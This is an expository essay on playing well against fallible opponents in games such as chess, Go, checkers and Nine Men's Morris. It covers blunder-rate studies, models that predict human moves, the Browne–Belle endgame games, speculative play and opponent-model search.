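The difference has to come from how easily the opponent blunders. A chess player can often make several weak moves, or even lose a pawn, and still draw. Go with a well-chosen komi allows no such room for error, since the side that should win may be ahead by only half a point. On the 5 × 5 board, for example, a solver has shown that Black can take the whole board and win by 25 points. Black would have to keep every point to win with a komi of 24.5, but could give up many points and still win with a komi of 7.5.

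Points also rank the moves that a table of wins and losses treats as equal. A Go player on the losing side can choose the move that keeps the deficit smallest, so that the opponent's next small mistake decides the game. Without this ranking, the player might fall 50 points behind without making a move that the table counts as a mistake, leaving the opponent a comfortable margin for error. In chess, a table can rank winning and losing moves by the number of moves to checkmate, but it treats all drawing moves as equal. PAllen expects a perfect Go player to beat today's programs every time. Nobody can check this without solving the full board, but the reasoning about margins makes it more plausible than the same claim about chess.

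### Many perfect strategies

A game can have more than one perfect strategy. Even the counter game has nine. With four or eight counters left, all three moves are equally good in theory, and every other pile allows only one perfect move, which gives 3 × 3 combinations. In chess, if two moves keep the draw at each of 40 turns, a player can choose from about a trillion perfect sequences.

Some of these strategies are better than others against an opponent who can make mistakes. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) gives a small example. The first player can end the game with a payoff of 0 or let the second player move. The second player then chooses whether the first player gets 0 or 1. Both first moves guarantee the first player 0, the value of the game, so both are perfect. But the first player can get 1 only by letting the second player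 move and make a mistake.

In another of their games, both first moves give the opponent a chance to make a mistake, which loses 1 point after one move and 2 after the other. The move that can lose the opponent 2 points looks better, unless the opponent has prepared only for that one. So to choose well among equal moves, a player needs to know or guess something about the opponent.

Strong chess engines can already treat easy and difficult draws as equal. Blass (2026), in *Which engine is best in winning drawn tablebases endgames?*, wanted an engine that could show where he had missed practical chances in his own games. He suspected that Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, was "too smart" for this, because it often recognises a drawn position and scores it 0.00, however hard the position is to defend. Another programmer in the discussion applied the same point to the first move of the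 game. If an engine could calculate that moving the king's pawn two squares and moving an edge pawn one square both lead to a draw, it would have no reason to prefer the first, although the first very likely gives better winning chances against a fallible opponent.

One participant objected that nobody can win a drawn ending unless the opponent blunders. If chess is a draw, the same is true of every game from the starting position.

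### Three policies

Suppose a player in a drawn position has three moves to choose from:

- Move A keeps the draw, and this opponent errs after it 2% of the time.
- Move B also keeps the draw, and the opponent errs after it 30% of the time.
- Move C loses if the opponent finds the refutation, and wins otherwise.

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the opponent's reply settles the result. Move A then draws 98% of the time and wins 2%, for an expected score of 0.98 × ½ + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51. Move B scores 0.70 × ½ + 0.30 × 1 = 0.65. Move C scores 1 − q, where q is the probability that the opponent finds its refutation, so it beats move B when q is below 35% and move A when q is below 49%.

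A player could follow one of three policies here. The first is to choose any move that preserves the value, which may mean A. The second is to choose the best of those moves, which is B. The third is to choose the best response to this opponent, even if it gives up theoretical value, which is C if the refutation is hard enough to find and B if it is not. The table is based on the assumption that the opponent finds the refutation 20% of the time.

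| Policy | Move | Score against this opponent | Score against a perfect opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value-preserving move | A or B | 0.51 or 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Best value-preserving move | B | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Best response | C | 0.80 | 0 |

A player who always got the result of move A would be about 7 rating points stronger than this opponent, and one who always got the result of move B would be about 108 points stronger. Neither player would ever blunder. Move C is a blunder, but it corresponds to a lead of about 240 points.

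If the player's estimates are right, the best response never scores less than the best value-preserving move, because it is chosen from a wider set of moves. The best value-preserving move, in turn, never scores less than an arbitrary value-preserving move. The rules of the game are enough, in principle, to find a value-preserving move, but finding the best one or the best response also requires a model of the opponent. An error in that model can do more harm to a player who chooses the best response. If the opponent turns out to be perfect, move C loses, while move B still draws.

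*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) shows the same three options in tic-tac-toe. In the plain line, the player opens in the centre, the opponent answers correctly in a corner, and the game is a draw. In the safe adapting line, the player opens in a corner because this opponent is known to answer that opening with a losing move. The corner is also a perfect opening, so the player risks nothing. In the risky line, the opponent opens in the centre and the player deliberately replies with a losing move, knowing that this opponent will make a mistake afterwards.

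They then suppose that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays perfectly. The safe line is better than the plain one whenever p is above zero, but the risky line is better than the plain one only when p exceeds ½. If the safe and risky lines were both available at the same move, the safe one would be better until p reached 1, because both would beat the modelled opponent and only the risky one could lose.

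The earlier example is less one-sided because move C wins more often than B against the modelled opponent. With the same kind of doubt about the model, B scores 0.5 + 0.15p and C scores 0.8p, so the player should choose C only if p is above about 77%. The gamble therefore requires considerable confidence in the model, even though the modelled opponent misses the refutation four times out of five.

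### What rating would a perfect player have?

Chess players and programmers have argued online for years about what rating a perfect player would have. Their estimates range from just above a grandmaster's rating to several thousand points above it, partly because they imagine different kinds of perfect player.

One side imagines a player who has the full table and picks at random among drawing moves. One participant in a forum discussion expected this player to draw 97 to 99% of games against grandmasters. If the player won the rest, the expected score would be 0.505 to 0.515, which is only about 3 to 10 rating points above the grandmasters.

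The draw rate is a guess, since nobody has the table. By the formula above, it would require grandmasters to blunder away a draw no more than about once in 1,300 moves, assuming 40 moves per game. That may not be absurd against an opponent who plays so aimlessly. A player who chose randomly among drawing moves would tend to give up space and material until hardly any drawing moves were left, and would start to find good moves only then. The grandmaster would usually have the more comfortable position and little reason to fear losing, but one who tries too hard to win such a position may well overreach.

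The same participant expected Stockfish to win more than 99% of its games against practically any group of humans. If both guesses are right, Stockfish would be rated nearly 800 points above the perfect player, and the Elo formula would predict a score of about 0.01 for the perfect player against it. But a perfect player who never loses from the starting position must score at least 0.5. No pair of ratings can fit all these results, because Elo gives each player a single number and here the outcome depends on who is playing whom.

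PAllen makes a similar point with a tournament. Suppose the perfect player scores 52% against every engine, while the best engine scores 48% against the perfect player and 60% against the weaker engines. If ten entrants each play one another once, the perfect player would average 4.68 points and the best engine 5.28. Another participant objected that the perfect player would be certain to win whenever an opponent blundered, while the engine might not. PAllen replied that the engine gets more of these opportunities, because its evaluations lead it towards positions in which similar engines tend to err. The percentages are invented, but they are consistent, so they show that a player who never loses need not finish first.

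Others in the dispute rate perfect play much higher. The forum discussion that produced the 97 to 99% guess began with four estimates, the first two of which are upper limits. A player who moves at random will, very rarely, play a perfect game by accident, so the rating gap to a perfect player must be finite. With 35 legal moves per turn and 40 turns, the limit is around 25,000. If the player instead chooses among three sensible moves, the limit falls to about 10,600. The third estimate extends a straight line through observed draw rates to 100%, which gives a rating of around 5,200. The fourth uses games that the engine Houdini played against itself at different search depths. Houdini gained about 66 points for each additional half-move, and extending that trend to 80 half-moves gives roughly 6,900.

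The two extrapolations are weak evidence, since neither trend has to stay linear. If deeper search brings diminishing returns, for example, 6,900 is too high. The draw rate also depends on how evenly matched the players are. A commenter in *the rating of a perfect player*, a chess website discussion, points out that players rated about 2700 often drew with each other, although the top engines now score close to 100% against players of that strength. So frequent draws between equals don't show that either is close to perfect. The commenter puts perfect play at least 1,000 points above 2700.

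In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) estimates that Elo ratings have a ceiling of about 4000. He argues that chess is a draw and that a sufficiently strong player can always steer the game into one, so greater skill eventually stops winning games. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it does not show where that ceiling is. One of his readers had estimated 3700 to 3800 by extrapolating draw rates.

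Computer scientist Kenneth Regan makes the most careful argument for a figure in this range in his University at Buffalo course notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). Regan calls a strategy "top-class" if its expected score is at least 0.25 against every opponent. That score corresponds to a rating deficit of about 190 points, which he rounds to 200. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player, even a perfect one, can be rated above the 3800s. He thinks it plausible that the best programs meet this standard, and considers 3500 to 4000 a reasonable range for perfect play.

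Regan's attempts to estimate a perfect player's rating directly from data were less successful. Extrapolating the share of moves that match an engine's first choice up to 100% gave a rating above 5000. Extrapolating the average error down to zero gave 3193 for games from late 2024, well below his reasonable range. In his University at Buffalo notes, he attributes this partly to the engine analysis, which cannot reliably measure play above about 3100.

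cosmobobak, who develops one of the stronger chess engines, distinguishes between an "optimal" player who picks any value-preserving move and one who maximises the expected score against the actual opponent. He expects Stockfish to draw easily with the first and lose to the second, which would be willing to blunder whenever it knew that Stockfish would miss the refutation. Measured against Stockfish, he thinks the two are likely thousands of Elo points apart.

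That is incompatible with Stockfish being top-class. If Stockfish always scored at least 0.25, even the best response could not score more than 0.75, and its lead over a player who only draws would be at most about 190 points. A lead of 2,000 points would require Stockfish to score about one point in 100,000 games. Much depends on whether the program is predictable. Regan requires that its play be slightly randomised, because an opponent who knew exactly how it would respond could steer towards its errors. If the program always gave the same reply in the same position, an opponent who found one winning line could repeat it to win every game with that colour.

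## How often do people err when the right move is known?

The blunder rates used so far, such as 1% or 5% per move, were assumptions. Measuring the real rate requires a large record of human moves and the game-theoretic value of each position where people made them. In chess, only tablebases supply those values, so the best evidence comes from endings with few pieces.

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan took about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million games from top international tournaments. They kept positions with at most six pieces, including the kings, and dropped those in which no move could be a blunder, including all lost positions. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by masters. For each decision, they used a tablebase to determine which legal moves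 preserved the value of the position and whether the player had chosen one of them.

### Blunder potential

The blunder potential of a position, written β, is the share of its legal moves that are blunders. If a player has ten legal moves and nine of them turn a win into a draw or a loss, β is 0.9. β is also the probability that a player moving at random would blunder.

People do much better than that. Anderson and colleagues describe their choices with a simple model, in which a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. With one sound move and nine blunders, the sound move has weight c and the blunders have a total weight of 9, so the player blunders with probability 9/(c + 9). For any blunder potential, the formula is

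blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

If c is 1, the player moves at random and the rate is β. The best-fitting c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the masters. At β = 0.9, the predicted rate is 0.9/(15 − 12.6), or about 38%, for the amateurs and 0.9/(100 − 89.1), or about 8%, for the masters.

The table shows the formula's result for several values of β, and the chance of making twenty such decisions in a row without a blunder.

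| β | Amateur blunder rate | Master blunder rate | Amateur survives 20 decisions | Master survives 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 86% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% | 57% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% | 28% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 6% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% | 0.008% | 18% |

At β = 0.9, an amateur has about one chance in 12,000 of getting through all twenty decisions. Even a master usually fails.

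The last two columns assume that errors are independent, which is unrealistic. Someone who knows the winning method in an ending tends to find every move, while someone who doesn't will go wrong early. Suppose that at β = 0.9 half of the amateurs never erred and the other half erred 75% of the time. The average blunder rate would still be 37.5%, but about half of the players would survive all twenty decisions. Differences between players therefore make survival more common than the table's figures.

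### Position, skill and time

A rise of 0.2 in blunder potential (β) affected the blunder rate more than a 600-point difference in rating did. Online players rated 1200 blundered less often at any given β than those rated 1800 did when β was 0.2 higher. The Elo formula gives a player rated 600 points above an opponent an expected score of 0.97. The pattern was similar in the masters' games, where players rated 2700 blundered more often at β = 0.9 than online players rated 1200 did at β = 0.3. On average, greater skill still reduced the blunder rate by about the same proportion at every level of β.

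Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict individual blunders. Half the amateur decisions in their test set were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A program given only the blunder potential was right 73% of the time. One given only the two players' ratings was right 55% of the time, and one given only the time left on the clock 53%. Combining all the information gave 75%.

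They then turned the task into an online quiz. Each question showed two positions, and people had to pick the one in which White had blundered. About 720 participants were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program. The program had an unfair advantage because it got the blunder potential from a tablebase, while the participants had to judge the positions for themselves.

Ratings are weak predictors of whether a player will blunder on a single move, even though a player rated 1800 nearly always beats one rated 1200. One reason is that small differences in the blunder rate add up over a game. The positions studied also varied so much in difficulty that the variation obscured the effect of skill. When Anderson and colleagues compared decisions in exactly the same position, rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

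The analysis of the online games focused on those that gave each player three minutes for the whole game. The blunder rate hardly changed until about ten seconds were left, and then rose steeply. A longer version of the study, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017), breaks this down by skill. With ten seconds left, players blundered on 5% to 7.5% of moves, depending on their rating. In the very last moments, the rate was close to 11% regardless of rating.

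The longer players thought about a move, the more often they blundered, from 4% of moves made almost instantly to more than 8% of moves that took over three seconds. Players seem to know when a position is difficult and spend more time on it, but not enough to make up for the difficulty. The extra thinking probably didn't make their moves worse.

### When stronger players do worse

Some endings occurred thousands of times in the online games, which made it possible to compare players of different strength in exactly the same position. In several common positions, the blunder rate was about the same across ratings, and in several others the stronger players blundered more often.

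In each example that Anderson and colleagues show, the player to move had a forced win and could not lose, so giving up the win was not a calculated risk, as there was nothing to gain. The 2017 version repeated the comparison using only decisions where the player had at least ten seconds left and thought for longer than the median of 0.735 seconds. The data became noisier but the pattern remained, so the stronger players were not simply moving too fast.

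Anderson and colleagues suggest a parallel with children learning English, who often say "spoke" at first, switch to "speaked" when they learn the rule for the past tense, and later return to "spoke". Improving chess players may likewise learn a rule that is usually right and apply it where it fails. If so, the best players should get these positions right again, but the data included too few such players to check.

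### What the study leaves out

Positions with six pieces or fewer are a small and unusual part of chess, and the fitted values of c might be quite different in a middlegame with thirty pieces. The gap between 15 and 100 also partly reflects the amateurs' three-minute limit, not just their weaker play, since tournament games usually last for hours.

Blunder potential is a crude measure of difficulty. It is very high when a player can recapture a queen and every other move loses, but almost nobody will miss the recapture. The measure is still useful because, among positions with only one sound move, those with more possible blunders were harder on average.

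The study also treats all drawing moves as equal, no matter how hard the resulting position is for the opponent to hold, so a player who always chose the draw that was easiest for the opponent would have a perfect record. Anderson and colleagues recognise this and mention speculative play as a possible extension. They also leave open whether stronger players steer their opponents towards positions with a high blunder potential.

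Engines can assess the rest of the game, but less reliably. Regan's *A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (2016) analysed over 1.15 million positions from games between evenly matched players, and counted a move as a large error if it lowered the engine's evaluation of the player's position by at least a pawn and a half. Players rated 2600 or more made about six times as many large errors when the engine put them slightly behind as when it put them slightly ahead.

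Regan doubts that the players were really so sensitive to a disadvantage of a few hundredths of a pawn, and suspects that the effect comes from how engines score positions. Engines score many complicated positions as exactly 0.00 because best play leads to a repetition. A mistake by a player who is slightly ahead often leads to one of these positions, which makes the mistake look small. Mistakes by a player who is slightly behind are not understated in this way. He predicts that the effect will not appear in games that forbid repetition or rarely end in draws. Tablebases avoid the problem because their values are exact.

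### Models that predict human moves

Predicting which move an opponent will play is more useful than knowing only that they are likely to blunder. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) presents Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. Maia is based on AlphaZero's design but was trained on people's games from the website Lichess instead of games against itself. Each network covers one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900, and was trained on 12 million games.

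Maia's best networks predicted the exact move a person played about 53% of the time. Stockfish matched people's moves 33% to 41% of the time, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish could search made it weaker, but did not make it err like a weak human. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones. Each Maia network did best on players close to the rating band it had learned from.

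Tablebases don't cover most of the positions in the Maia study, so the researchers defined a serious mistake as a move that lowers a player's estimated chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. A separate network predicted whether a player would make one. On a set in which half the moves were serious mistakes, it was right 71.7% of the time when given the ratings, the clock and the engine's evaluation, and 67.7% when given only the board. For common positions, another network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of players would make a serious mistake. Groups are easier to predict than individuals, perhaps because much of the randomness averages out.

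*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. It was almost two percentage points more accurate than the best single Maia network. Changing the player's rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%. Like Maia, it was worse at predicting bad moves than good ones, because people tend to agree on good moves and go wrong in many different ways. No model can get close to 100% accuracy, because even the same player may choose differently when a position comes up again.

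Newer models predict better partly because they use the earlier moves of the game. In theory, the current position is almost all that matters, but people have plans and habits. The 2017 tablebase study had already found a sign of this. In more than 10% of common positions, the blunder rate differed by at least five percentage points depending on which of the two most frequent moves the opponent had just played.

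*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3, which predicts players' moves from the current position and the seven before it. On 884,049 positions from fast online games, Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie, a 2025 model that reads the whole sequence of moves, and 52.0% for Maia-2. The test excluded the first ten moves of each game and everything after a player first dropped below 30 seconds, so it provides little evidence about play under severe time pressure, when blunders are most common.

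Tarun Kumar S's model in *Otter* (2026) also uses the remaining time, along with the last 20 moves. It correctly predicts 55.2% of moves in somewhat slower games, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Maia-3's. He reports that move history added 5.2 percentage points to a version given only the position, and that the clock added another 2.4. That puts the position-only version at about 47.6%, well below Maia-2's result in its own tests, so a better starting model might have gained less. The clock helped in every rating band, which fits the tablebase evidence that time affects players of all strengths.

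Researchers can also adapt a model to one person. *Matilda* (2026) reports that an earlier method improved accuracy by four to five percentage points but needed at least 5,000 games by the player. Maia4All (2025) needs only about 20 games because it starts from what it has learned about similar players. That makes it practical to model a particular opponent, at least among the club-level players these systems cover.

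A model can predict people's mistakes without explaining why they make them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where Maia-2 makes a serious mistake when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting, so the network still represented threats even when its low-rated predictions did not reflect them. Retraining only the network's final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. A human beginner who makes the same mistake may not have seen the threat.

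## How can a player who knows the solution set problems for one who does not?

In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne played two games against Belle, a chess program by Ken Thompson. Browne had a king and queen against Belle's king and rook, which chess books treated as an easy win. Belle had a table of every position in this ending.

Both games began in positions with a depth of 31, meaning that the side with the queen needs 31 moves to capture the rook or give mate against perfect defence. Under the fifty-move rule, Browne could waste 19 moves and still win in time. In the first game he had wasted 20 by move 33, and the result was a draw. After a week of preparation he tried again, wasted exactly 19, and captured the rook on move 50.

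Belle's position was lost from the start, so none of its moves could be a blunder, and it could only hold out. When several moves held out equally long against perfect play, Belle apparently chose one at random. But Browne was not a perfect player, and he would not have won the second game if he had wasted one more move.

### Estimating the opponent's skill

Haworth (2003), in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, worked out how Belle could have chosen between such moves. He describes a winning player by a single number, c, for competence, and the player moves to a position of depth a with probability proportional to a^(−c). If c is 0, every move is equally likely, and the larger c is, the more reliably the player finds the fastest win. The calculations for Browne also assume that he never gives up the win altogether.

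Suppose a defender has two moves that hold out equally long. After option 1, the winner has three replies, leading to depths of 10, 12 and 12. After option 2, the winner has six replies, one leading to a depth of 10 and five to a depth of 11. A perfect player reaches a depth of 10 either way.

Option 1 is the better defence against a player who moves at random, because it leads to an average depth of (10 + 12 + 12)/3 = 11.33, compared with (10 + 5 × 11)/6 = 10.83 for option 2. A player with c = 20 is (10/12)^20 ≈ 0.026 times as likely to choose a reply that leads to depth 12 as to choose the best reply, and (10/11)^20 ≈ 0.149 times as likely to choose one that leads to depth 11.

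| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Depths after the winner's reply | 10, 12, 12 | 10, 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 |
| Average depth, random mover | 11.33 | 10.83 |
| Average depth, c = 20 | 10.10 | 10.43 |
| Chance of the best reply, c = 20 | 95% | 57% |

Option 2 is therefore better against the stronger player. Mistakes after option 1 are more serious, but a player with c = 20 rarely makes them. The two options are about equally good against a player with c = 7.

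The defender has to infer c from the winner's moves, using Bayes' rule. The new probability of each value of c is proportional to its old probability times the chance that a player with that c would have made the observed move. Suppose the defender initially thinks c is equally likely to be 0 or 20, plays option 2, and sees the winner find the reply to depth 10. A random mover (c = 0) would do this 17% of the time and a player with c = 20 would do it 57% of the time, so the probability that c is 20 rises to 77%. If the winner moves to depth 11 instead, that probability falls to 34%.

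Haworth applied this rule to Browne's moves, starting with equal probabilities for c = 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. *Model Endgame Analysis*, a later paper by Haworth and Andrist, used a finer scale and put Browne at 19.5 by the end of the first game and 18.4 by the end of the second. By this measure, the week of preparation had not made him stronger, although he wasted fewer moves.

In the second game, Haworth identified four turns on which Belle had a choice between equally good moves, and Belle's choice matched his model's on only one of them. On move 10, for example, Belle moved its rook to a4. That was the better square against players with c below 6.3, but e4 was better against anyone stronger, including Browne. Haworth estimates the advantage of the best choices at about 0.3 moves. Since Browne had no moves to spare, he concludes that Belle might have earned a second draw. This is only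 a possibility, because 0.3 is an average and a different rook move would have led to a different game.

Browne may also have been lucky to win at all. Haworth and Andrist simulated 2,000 games between a player with c = 20 and a perfect defender, starting from Browne's two positions and without the fifty-move rule. The games averaged 96 moves and ranged from 37 to 395. They calculate that such a player would finish within fifty moves only 12.67% of the time, which gives about a 24% chance of winning at least one of two games.

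A single game gives only a rough estimate of competence, but that is often good enough. The simulated player's true value was always 20, and the estimates after one game ranged from 14.7 to 40.7. For any value in this range, Belle's best choice at move 10 would have been to put its rook on e4. On move 12, the best of four rook moves changes at c = 19.7, very close to Browne's estimated level, but near such a boundary the two moves are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one does little harm.

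A more serious weakness is that the basic model uses only depth. It assigns the same probability to a check and a quiet king move that lead to the same depth, but people do not choose moves that way.

### When giving up depth pays

Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, examined how people play the same ending. In 24 master games, 79 of the 245 moves made by the player with the queen delayed the win, by an average of 2.24 moves each. At that rate, masters facing perfect defence could expect to win within fifty moves only from a depth of 14 or less. The masters tended to give check, make direct threats and limit the rook's options, and seldom chose quiet moves.

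Jansen asked whether a defender could use such habits in speculative play, which means choosing a move because this opponent is likely to err after it, even if the move is theoretically worse. The defender, whose position is already lost, accepts one that a perfect player would win sooner, hoping that the actual opponent will take longer. This risks less than deliberately turning a draw into a loss.

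In one of the test games, for example, the program was in check and had two reasonable king moves. Against best play, it could hold out for 19 moves by moving to g6 but only 18 by moving to f6. After the move to g6, the opponent would have had five equally fast replies, all direct threats. After the move to f6, the single fastest reply was a quiet king move. The program moved to f6, and its opponent, an International Master, replied with a queen move that wasted four moves.

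Such gambles can also go wrong, and Jansen derived a condition for when they pay. In his simplified model, the defender chooses between the best move and one that gives up some depth. The opponent makes a mistake with probability p after either move. The defender predicts whether this will happen, and each prediction is wrong with probability e. A speculative defender picks the inferior move only when the prediction is that the opponent will err after it and would reply correctly to the best move. On average, this pays only if the opponent's typical mistake is larger than the defender's sacrifice by a factor of more than

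(p + e − 2pe)(1 − p − e + 2pe) / (p(1 − p)(1 − 2e)).

For an opponent who errs on one move in three, as the masters did, the formula gives these values:

| Share of predictions that are wrong | Opponent's mistake must exceed the sacrifice by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 15% | 1.5 |
| 25% | 2.2 |
| 40% | 5.6 |
| 50% | Never pays |

With mistakes of 2.24 moves, giving up one move is worthwhile only if fewer than about a quarter of the predictions are wrong, and giving up two only if no more than about 4% are. Jansen roughly estimated that 15% to 40% of his own predictions were wrong.

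Opponents of middling strength are the best targets. If 15% of the predictions are wrong, the required factor is 4.5 instead of 1.5 when p is either 5% or 95%. At 5% there are few mistakes to provoke, and at 95% the opponent would very probably err after the best move too. When two moves are equally good, as they were for Belle, the sacrifice is zero and any prediction better than a coin toss helps.

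Jansen tested the idea on players ranging from amateurs to an International Master, and on a chess computer. His programs predicted replies from a few rules about checks, threats and similar features, searched two moves ahead for each side, and chose the move with the greatest expected depth. In the first series of games, the program could give up to four moves of depth at a time. Its opponents wasted 1.36 moves per turn, compared with 0.99 against a program that always defended perfectly. But the speculative program also gave away about 0.42 moves per turn, which cancelled the gain. A second series, with a limit of three moves, had much the same result.

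The programs made their opponents err more, but gave up too much to do so. Jansen then lowered the limit to one move. This version did better than perfect defence against two of the three people who played it, but they played too few games for the result to be conclusive.

Haworth is more sceptical. He ran the position with the two king moves through his own model and found that giving up the move helps only against players with c below 2.5, far weaker than Browne. He doubts that Belle could ever have gained by giving up depth. His model, however, does not account for the fact that the only good reply was a quiet one, which is why Jansen's program favoured the trap. The International Master's mistake fits Jansen's account, but a single reply is weak evidence for it.

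Haworth expects speculative play to have more potential in harder endings, where even good players make mistakes. Two bishops against a knight is such an ending. In *Deeper model endgame analysis*, Andrist and Haworth calculate that a player with c = 20 needs 3,444 moves on average to win it from a depth of 31, compared with 97 for queen against rook. The fifty-move rule would end nearly all of these games long before that.

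### Telling draws apart

Depth doesn't help in a drawn position, where a table treats all drawing moves as equal.

Jonathan Schaeffer's checkers program Chinook faced this problem against Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician who had dominated the game for four decades. In their 1992 title match, Tinsley won four games, Chinook won two, and they drew the other 33. They drew all six games of a 1994 rematch before Tinsley withdrew due to illness. Tinsley blundered so rarely that Chinook had to make the most of its few chances. Its endgame tables often showed that a position was drawn while there was still plenty of play left. By themselves, the tables did not distinguish draws in which Tinsley had to find several exact moves from those he could hold easily. Schaeffer therefore had Chinook run small searches in positions that the tables listed as draws. We can't tell from the match results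 how much this helped, since nobody played a comparable match without it.

*Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2014) builds the distinction between draws into the table itself. In Nine Men's Morris, two players first place nine stones each on a board with 24 points and then slide them along its lines. A player who forms a row of three, called a mill, removes an opposing stone. A player who is down to two stones or cannot move loses. The game is a draw with perfect play, and programs that relied on its strong solution often drew even against novices, because they moved into positions that were easy for the opponent to draw.

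Gévay and Danner call their remedy an "ultra-strong" solution. It builds on retrograde analysis, the backward procedure that fills ordinary tables:

1. Sort all positions into classes by the number of stones each player has on the board and the number each still has to place.
2. Give each class a score that estimates how promising it is. One version of the score uses the share of positions in the class that are won, lost or drawn. The other is simply the difference in stones.
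3. Start with the classes in which a game can end up, and work back towards the opening.
4. Within each class, mark the wins and losses first. Then mark the positions from which a player can steer towards the most favourable draw in another class, then the next most favourable, and so on.
5. The positions still unmarked are draws in which neither player gains by leaving the class, and they receive the score of the class itself.

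Each drawn position then has a score for the class in which play will settle if both sides keep aiming for the best draw they can get. In a drawn position, the program picks the move with the highest score. If several moves tie, it picks the one that keeps play longest in classes better than the final one. This is an attempt at the best value-preserving move, one of the three policies compared earlier.

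In one game, for example, a strong human opponent made three mistakes. One led to a slightly worse draw, and another to a draw with three stones against six. The last one lost the game, and it was the only one that would have shown up as a mistake in an ordinary table. Gévay and Danner report that opponents heading for the ending with three stones against six almost always blundered before they got there.

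They also played matches of at least 200 games against a conventional program that searched a limited number of positions per move. The table shows how often each version won.

| Positions searched by the opponent (millions) | Strong solution | Ultra-strong, scored by results | Ultra-strong, scored by stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 17% | 57% | 52% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 21% | 42% | 51% |
| 0.4–0.8 | 17% | 28% | 36% |
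| 0.8–1.6 | 12% | 25% | 32% |

Both ultra-strong versions won more often than the strong solution at every setting. To the researchers' surprise, the cruder score based on stones did better in three of the four matches. All three programs have access to the value of every position, so the difference in results comes entirely from how they choose among drawing moves.

On a games website, the ultra-strong program won 18 of 36 games against players with the site's "master" title, while the strong solution won 11 of 47. If the remaining games were all draws, these results correspond to leads of about 190 and 80 Elo points. The samples are small, and the two programs may not have faced equally good players. The ultra-strong program also won 6 of 19 games against the site's strongest player.

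Despite its name, an ultra-strong solution proves nothing beyond what the ordinary strong solution proves. The scores are estimates, and Gévay and Danner lowered one of them by hand because the program favored positions with eight stones against nine too strongly. The method is also of little use in games with few draws. Morabaraba, a southern African variant with twelve stones each, is a win for the first player. As the second player, the program usually lost, or went straight from a lost position to a won one when its opponent blundered, so the scores for draws made no difference.

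Gévay and Danner tried looking only one move ahead to choose among the best moves, using simple rules such as leaving the opponent with as few good replies as possible. These rules had no significant effect. The difficulties that opponents failed to handle apparently developed over many moves.

### Searching with a model of the opponent

Most chess and Go positions are not in any table, so a program has to estimate their values as well as the opponent's replies. Ordinary game search assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Opponent-model search, which researchers developed in the early 1990s, instead predicts which reply the opponent will choose.

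In its basic form, the program uses its own method of evaluating positions, which it treats as correct, and a copy of the opponent's. On the opponent's turns in the search, it uses the copy to predict the opponent's reply and its own method to evaluate where that reply leads. On its own turns, it picks the move with the best result under these predictions.

Suppose that one move is worth 4 points to the program whatever the opponent does. Another move allows two replies, one that leaves the program with 1 point and one that leaves it with 9. Ordinary search scores each move by the opponent's best reply, so it scores the second move at 1 point and chooses the safer first move. Opponent-model search chooses the riskier second move if the model predicts that the opponent will prefer the reply that leaves the program with 9.

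Such a prediction may be reasonable if the opponent looks less far ahead than the program does. An opponent who sees four moves ahead might capture a pawn without noticing that this loses a piece on the sixth move. *Strategies Anticipating a Difference in Search Depth using Opponent-Model Search* (2001) describes a program that searches less deeply when predicting the opponent's moves than when choosing its own. Simulated games and experiments in Othello supported the strategy.

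The main risk is that the model is wrong. In the example, if the opponent finds the better reply, the program gets 1 point instead of the 4 it could have had. As with the earlier gamble on a missed refutation, the risky move is worthwhile only if the model is right often enough, here more than 37.5% of the time. The basic method does not include this condition, because it treats its prediction as certain.

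A model of the opponent can be wrong if the opponent has studied since the games it is based on, as Browne did between his two games, or notices the trap and sets one in return. Small errors also compound in the search, because a long line of play depends on every prediction along the way. If each predicted reply is right 57% of the time, roughly Maia-3's accuracy on human chess moves, and errors are independent, five predicted replies in a row will all be right only about 6% of the time.

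An error in the program's own evaluation can do just as much damage. Suppose the program rates a position at 9 points when it is really worth 1, and the opponent judges it correctly. The opponent model will accurately predict that the opponent will willingly enter this position, and the program will treat that as a mistake and steer toward the position. Ordinary search offers some protection because it assumes that the opponent will avoid any position the program rates so highly.

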